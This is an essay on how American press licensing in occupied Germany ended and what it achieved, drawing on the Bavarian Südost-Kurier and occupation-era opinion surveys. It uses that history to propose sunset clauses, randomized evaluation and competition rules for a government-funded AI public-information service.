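In 1949 the Americans let anyone in their zone publish a newspaper, and most of the licensed newspapers survived the new competition. Frei calls the remaking of the media probably the most successful of the Allies' social reforms in Germany, but success could mean that the new newspapers lasted, that German journalism improved, or that Germans changed their minds because of what they read. The evidence is strong for the newspapers' survival, reasonable for better journalism and weak for a change of mind. A government planning an AI intervention should decide beforehand which of these results it wants, because each needs different evidence.

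### How licensing ended in each state

The Americans would not end licensing in a state until that state had a press law they could accept. They had already vetoed a draft law covering all the states in their zone because it left newspapers too exposed to officials. Bremen passed a law in December 1948, Württemberg-Baden in April 1949 and Hesse in June.

Bavaria took longest. Its parliament voted unanimously for a press law on 22 June 1949, but the Americans objected to a clause requiring a newspaper's responsible editor to live in Bavaria and be at least 25. For two months the former publishers could advertise their newspapers but not sell them. Some sold "trial issues" at the normal price, and the military government reminded them that this was illegal. On 22 August the military government stopped waiting for parliament to correct the law and issued General Licence No. 3, which let people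 publish without individual permission. The state's law gazette, the *Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt* (1949), confirms the date.

Fattmann's *Der SPD-Presse-Unternehmensbereich nach dem Zweiten Weltkrieg*, a history of the Social Democratic press, dates the end of licensing in the whole American zone to 4 July 1949. That date cannot be right for Bavaria, though it may be right for another state. The British and French followed in late September.

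The three Western High Commissioners warned that they would act if German authorities failed to protect a democratic press, according to a newspaper report of 2 September 1949, *Revival Of Nazi Press Will Be Barred*. They also reserved the right to resume full authority.

### The former publishers return

Before licensing ended, the military government expected former publishers in Bavaria to bring out 106 newspapers. In the summer of 1951, they were publishing 119 local papers there. These outnumbered the formerly licensed papers by six to one, but the licensed papers still sold three times as many copies in total, according to Frei. On those ratios, the average licensed paper sold 18 times as many copies as the average local one. Only two of the 119 sold more than 20,000 copies, the circulation of the smallest licensed paper.

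The Americans had shut out former publishers as a class, including some whom the Nazis had persecuted. Anton Miller, who published the *Traunsteiner Wochenblatt*, had been jailed several times for opposing the regime. The Jewish owners of the Ullstein company, once the dominant newspaper publisher in Berlin, had sold it under duress in 1934 and then lost most of the money to the Nazi state. Berndt (2020), in *Die Restitution des Ullstein-Verlags (1945-52)*, reports that they recovered the firm only in January 1952 and waited several more months for a licence to publish a daily. In the meantime its plant had printed the licensed *Tagesspiegel*. Ullstein soon ran into financial trouble, and the publisher Axel Springer had taken it over completely by 1959. Family quarrels contributed to the firm's decline, as did the long delay, which let other publishers establish themselves in its market.

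American officials feared that the returning papers would be nationalist and antisemitic. In October 1949 their chief press officer in Bavaria, Ernst Langendorf, conceded that former Nazis had been "less successful than we feared" as publishers. In Schleswig-Holstein, in the British zone, nine licensed papers faced 39 relaunched ones. Oddey's *Lizenzen, Entnazifizierung und Konzentration* examined about 110 denazification files and found that 75 percent of the chief editors and publishers active in 1937 were back in the business by late 1951. Even so, the feared wave of Nazi newspapers did not come. Many of these men worked hard at sounding democratic because they wanted people to forget what they had printed before.

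This weakens the case for screening editors, at least as a permanent measure. It doesn't show that screening was unnecessary in 1945, because the same men came back to a country that had courts, elected governments and established competitors, and the Allies were still monitoring it.

### What years without competitors were worth

The licensed papers had several advantages when their rivals returned, including their existing subscribers. They had kept nearly all of them after the currency reform of June 1948, even though money became scarce and there was suddenly much more to buy. The combined circulation of Bavaria's daily papers fell by about 5 percent in July and was back above two million in August, helped by two new licences.

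They also had the printing presses. Most licensees worked in plants that belonged to former publishers, so from 1946 the ICD pressed for leases that would outlast licensing. The Bavarian office in charge of confiscated property resisted this for years. Many owners eventually signed, often in return for a prospective share in the licensed newspaper, and the military government imposed leases in a few remaining cases shortly before it gave up its powers. After licensing ended, a former publisher was free to start a newspaper, but a competitor might still be leasing his presses.

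The Social Democrats' newspapers suggest how much an early start helped. The British licensed papers close to the party from 1946, while the Americans allowed no party papers. When licensing ended, the party started dailies in the American zone. These sold between 4,000 and 22,000 copies in October 1949, according to Fattmann, and remained at that level for years. In the British zone, the *Hannoversche Presse* sold 155,000 copies in 1955. The earlier start cannot explain the whole gap, because the party was stronger in some regions than in others, but Fattmann also thinks that competing with established rivals hurt the latecomers.

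The advantage was not permanent. The circulation of *Telegraf*, a Social Democratic paper in Berlin, fell from 530,000 in 1946 to 74,000 in 1960, and the paper closed in 1972.

The licensees also benefited from Nazi press policy. Bavaria had almost 500 newspapers at the end of 1932 and about 100 at the end of Nazi rule. The area covered by one licensed paper once had about 25 papers, and at least five of them were still publishing when the war ended. Many small publishers would have struggled to return even without American licensing. Frei argues that the licensing programme continued a concentration of the press that the Nazis had accelerated, and that most of this was irreversible by 1949. The lasting structure of the West German press is therefore only partly an American achievement.

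### The *Südost-Kurier*, a good newspaper that failed

The *Südost-Kurier*, founded in Bad Reichenhall in May 1946, did not survive. Its editor, Josef Felder, was a Social Democrat, and its readers were mostly Catholic and conservative. The political difference hardly affected sales while the paper had no local competitors. In March 1947 it reported demand for 15,000 more copies than it could print.

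Felder knew this would change, and in 1948 and 1949 he added a third weekly issue, a local history supplement, a women's section and pages for refugees. He also used less dignified methods, such as a prize competition that required entrants to send in their subscription receipts. He had as many as nine local rivals at once, and his fellow licensee, Heinrich Haug, left in August 1949 to run one of them.

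| Year | Circulation of the *Südost-Kurier* |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 54,000 |
| 1948 | 52,000 |
| 1949, after licensing ended | 27,000 |
| 1950 | 22,000 |
| 1953 | 17,400 |
| 1954 | 20,900 |

Readers left the *Südost-Kurier* for papers that were no better. In its last year it appeared four times a week with about 44 pages in all, while its rivals appeared three times a week with at least a quarter fewer pages. Frei thinks many families returned out of loyalty to a title they had taken for generations, and that others disliked Felder's politics or his habit of exposing local quarrels. Social Democrats, refugees and better-educated readers tended to stay. A sales figure from before 1949 would have shown almost nothing about which of these groups wanted the paper.

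Felder paid one rival's publisher 5,000 marks to give up after less than three weeks, but he could not replace his printing plant. His lease was running out, he had no capital to build his own plant, and the Social Democratic Party did not step in. Early in 1954 he agreed with the former publishers to close, and the last issue appeared on New Year's Eve.

The licensed *Passauer Neue Presse*, which competed with him in the district of Altötting, still exists. Its publisher, Hans Kapfinger, was a Catholic conservative who had lost his job as a journalist in 1933, and he suited the region's politics much better than Felder did. He launched an Altötting edition in June 1949, before the former publishers could start, and sold it very cheaply. In September the local American official reported that the paper had lost few subscribers and credited Kapfinger's "acid editorials". Kapfinger had also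 hired a former Nazi Party press officer for the district as local editor, an appointment that the designers of the licensing programme would not have liked.

Felder's *Südost-Kurier* influenced the newspapers that replaced it. When the *Berchtesgadener Anzeiger* returned in 1949, its publisher promised to stay out of politics, and its first issues contained almost no political news. It was soon printing about two pages of news an issue, and by 1955 it advertised itself as current, comprehensive and true. Frei finds that the *Reichenhaller Tagblatt*, which took over Felder's local readers, had kept little more than its title from before the war and had borrowed a great deal from the *Südost-Kurier*. The improvement had limits. When a faith healer drew crowds near Rosenheim in 1949, the *Traunsteiner Nachrichten* gave his cures a full page, while Felder went to the healer's press conference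 and mocked him.

This is the best evidence that licensing improved journalism, but it comes from one corner of Bavaria that Frei chose partly for its good records. Oddey is less positive about the press in Schleswig-Holstein. It gave conservative parties' speeches more space than the Social Democrats', and British officers complained that the licensed papers themselves printed Nazi phrases and partisan editorials. Still, a newspaper can raise its competitors' standards even if it fails commercially. A public AI service might do the same, so an evaluation that counted only its users could miss much of its effect.

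### What the occupation's surveys found

The Americans tried to measure opinion through the ICD's own survey unit, which began polling in October 1945 and had completed 72 surveys by September 1949. Anna and Richard Merritt later collected these in *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (1970). The unit's work was careful by the standards of the 1940s. It chose people from the registers for ration cards, which nearly everyone needed, and sent German interviewers to question them. A typical survey in the later years covered about 3,000 people in the zone.

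Most people trusted the post-war news more than the wartime news. The wartime news was a low standard, since the Propaganda Ministry had kept announcing victories while the front moved towards Germany. It would have been a better test of trust to ask readers whether they believed particular stories in their local paper, and to compare towns where the paper suited local politics with towns where it didn't.

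Pollsters also asked a question closer to the programme's purpose, which was whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. Between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent chose the second answer. That share was 55 percent in August 1947 and stayed near that level for the rest of the occupation. The share who called National Socialism a bad idea fell from 41 to 30 percent.

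The change is too large to be a sampling accident, and it went the wrong way during years when the Americans had approved nearly every local newspaper Germans could buy. This does not prove that the licensed press failed, because the figure might have risen further without it. Food was short in the very cold winter of 1946–47, many Germans resented denazification, and people may have remembered the prosperous 1930s more fondly by comparison. Some may also have held the same opinion in 1945 but hidden it from an interviewer who worked for the army. Leo Crespi, an American pollster, later tested this by having some interviewers say they worked for the military government and others say they worked for a German institute. The answers differed on some sensitive questions, mostly by modest amounts.

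### Did the media change German attitudes?

Most of the change in German attitudes came long after licensing had ended. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off. About 40 percent chose the years from 1933 to 1939, and 2 percent chose the present. By 1963, 62 percent chose the present. In 1959 the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people what they were proud of in their country. Seven percent of West Germans mentioned its political institutions, compared with 85 percent of Americans. By 1978 the West German share was 31 percent.

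Economic recovery fits this timing better than newspaper licensing does. In 1947, hungry Germans could look back on the full employment of 1938 as better times, but by 1963 they could prefer the present to both years. Recovery probably also made democracy more popular, because West Germans had not seen it work so well before.

The Cold War also gave West Germans a reason to support elections, an American alliance and a free press, because the alternative was Soviet rule. They could do so without thinking any worse of Hitler. This makes it hard to credit the licensed press even with the support for democracy that did appear before 1949, when the Soviet threat was widely feared and the Americans were running their own campaign against communism.

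There is also good evidence for generational change as an explanation. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The share with extreme views was two to three times as high as in the whole population. This difference remained after fifty years or more of democratic newspapers and broadcasting. Much of the national improvement must therefore have come from younger people replacing the Nazi-era generation.

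To separate the effect of American policy from other influences, a 2012 working paper by Voigtländer and Voth compared the occupation zones. It found less antisemitism in the former British zone than in the American one, and linked the difference to German resentment of the Americans' more ambitious denazification. But Hamburg and rural Bavaria had different politics long before 1945, and the zones differed in schools and trials as well as newspapers. The comparison is therefore some evidence against the American programme as a whole, but very little evidence about its press policy.

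Differences in television reception allow a cleaner comparison. Hills and distance kept West German channels out of the area around Dresden, in East Germany. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that East Germans who could receive the channels were more satisfied with their communist government than those who could not, probably because the programs entertained them. The channels came from the independent public broadcasters that had grown out of the occupation, but they did not have the political effect that Western governments would have hoped for. Nobody has an equally good comparison for the licensed newspapers.

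The evidence supports Frei's conclusion that a newspaper cannot change basic political attitudes within a few years. The mayor of Traunstein, a frequent target of the *Südost-Kurier*, said in its last issue that the paper had tried to establish democratic thinking and tolerance, but had also left bitterness among people who had kept clear of the Nazis.

### A date on which the powers end

Suppose a government responds to a capability shock by paying a company to run an AI service that answers questions about elections and public benefits. The government puts the service on official websites and in libraries and schools. This is far milder than licensing, but it gives one company public money, a steady supply of users and an official recommendation.

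The law should end the arrangement after two years unless the legislature votes to renew it. Bavaria's licensees had just under four years without ordinary competition, long enough to establish most of them for decades, and AI products change faster than newspapers did. Expiry should be automatic because, if it required another law, anyone who benefits from the arrangement could prolong it by delaying that law, as the dispute over the age and address of Bavarian editors prolonged licensing by two months.

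An independent evaluator should publish its findings three months before the vote. The ICD polled Germans about the results of its own work. Its staff reported unwelcome answers honestly, but a government under political pressure might not. The evaluator needs its full budget at the start and should be required to publish every survey it conducts.

Some events should end the arrangement early:

- The service makes more serious errors about voting rules than the leading commercial chatbots in two quarterly audits in a row.
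- A court finds that officials secretly told the company how to answer political questions.
- The company refuses the evaluator access to the service or its records.

A fall in public trust should lead to a public hearing within 30 days, but should not end the service automatically. Otherwise, a party that disliked the service could try to end it by telling its supporters to report distrust. The government should not copy the High Commissioners' right to take their powers back. If the problem returns after the two years, the legislature can vote again on the evidence available then.

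### Surveys before the service starts, and people who do not get it

The occupation ran its first survey after the Nazi regime had fallen, the Allies had closed the old press and the first licensed newspapers had appeared. No honest poll from the Nazi years existed for comparison. A government can do better with AI by starting annual surveys now, before anyone knows what the shock will be. Each survey should repeat the same questions about where people get political information, whether they trust it and whether they know some basic facts. The evaluator should report trust separately for each party's supporters and measure behaviour, such as voter registration, as well as opinions.

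Measuring the result also requires a comparison group. The Americans licensed newspapers in different towns at different times, but didn't use this to make a comparison. Regensburg got a licensed newspaper in October 1945, and Straubing, less than 50 kilometres away, got one in August 1947. However, the Americans had put larger and more important cities first, so later differences between such towns might have had nothing to do with the newspapers. The new AI service could avoid this problem by starting in half of a country's districts, chosen at random, and reaching the others a year later.

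Imagine that the evaluator gives people a short quiz about how to vote, with the following average scores:

| | Before | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the service | 52% | 61% | 9 points |
| Districts still waiting | 52% | 57% | 5 points |

Scores rose by 9 points where the service was available, but they also rose by 5 points where nobody had it, perhaps because an election was approaching. The best estimate of the service's effect is therefore 4 points, although a minister would be tempted to announce 9. If each percentage is the share of 2,000 people who got one question right, with new people in every survey, the margin of error on that estimate is about 4.3 points, so the service might have had no effect. With 8,000 people in each survey, the margin would fall to about 2.2 points, and the same result would be fairly convincing. Since people in one district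 tend to resemble each other, the real margins would be somewhat wider, and the evaluator would do better to include many districts than to question more people in each.

### Keeping a temporary advantage temporary

The company running the service would gain users, data about what people ask, and a reputation for being official. Its competitors could end up like the Social Democrats' new dailies in 1949. To prevent this, the contract should let users take their saved conversations and settings to another chatbot. The company should also remove personal details from what it learns about common questions and errors, then share it with its competitors. When the two years end, the official websites should offer several services in random order and ask people to choose, because many would otherwise stay with the one they already had.

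While it holds the contract, the company should not be allowed to buy competing services or pay them to withdraw. Felder's 5,000 marks affected one small newspaper, but a leading AI company could afford to buy or pay off every serious rival. The government should avoid excluding whole categories of company from the next contract. Former publishers included both a man who had run a Nazi Party paper and men whom the party had ruined. A ban on, for example, every company that had once had a serious safety failure could be just as crude. Individual decisions with a right of appeal would be slower but fairer.

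The *Südost-Kurier* illustrates the opposite danger. A service that depends on government computers may disappear, however good it is, if it loses them on the day the contract ends. The company could rent the computers at the market price for another six months, on terms also open to its competitors. Felder's lease gave him about five years but kept the owner out of his own plant. Computing power is easier to divide than a printing works, so nobody would need to wait for the company to leave.

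### What the plan could not measure

The comparison between districts would miss any effect that spread to the whole country. If commercial chatbots improved their answers because journalists kept comparing them with the public service, people in the waiting districts would benefit too, and the estimate of the service's effect would be too low. Readers of the *Reichenhaller Tagblatt* benefited in much the same way from a newspaper that many of them had never liked.

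It also could not establish whether the service had prevented a disaster. A government may introduce such a service mainly to stop false information from disrupting a close election, but close elections are rare, and one that goes smoothly might have done so without the service. The Americans likewise could not establish whether their controls had kept the Nazi press from returning.

Some harms would be hard to detect. An engineer might drop a critical answer because the contract was up for renewal, just as a licensee could drop an article after seeing what happened to Emil Carlebach. An auditor can check the answers people receive but usually cannot know about those someone dropped.

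No two-year study can measure lasting changes in attitude. Voigtländer and Voth could measure the effect of a Nazi childhood because people who had one were still answering surveys in 2006. The evaluator could arrange to question the same people again after ten and twenty years, which would cost little compared with the service itself. But by then those people would have used many other AI systems, and nobody could be sure which systems had influenced their views.
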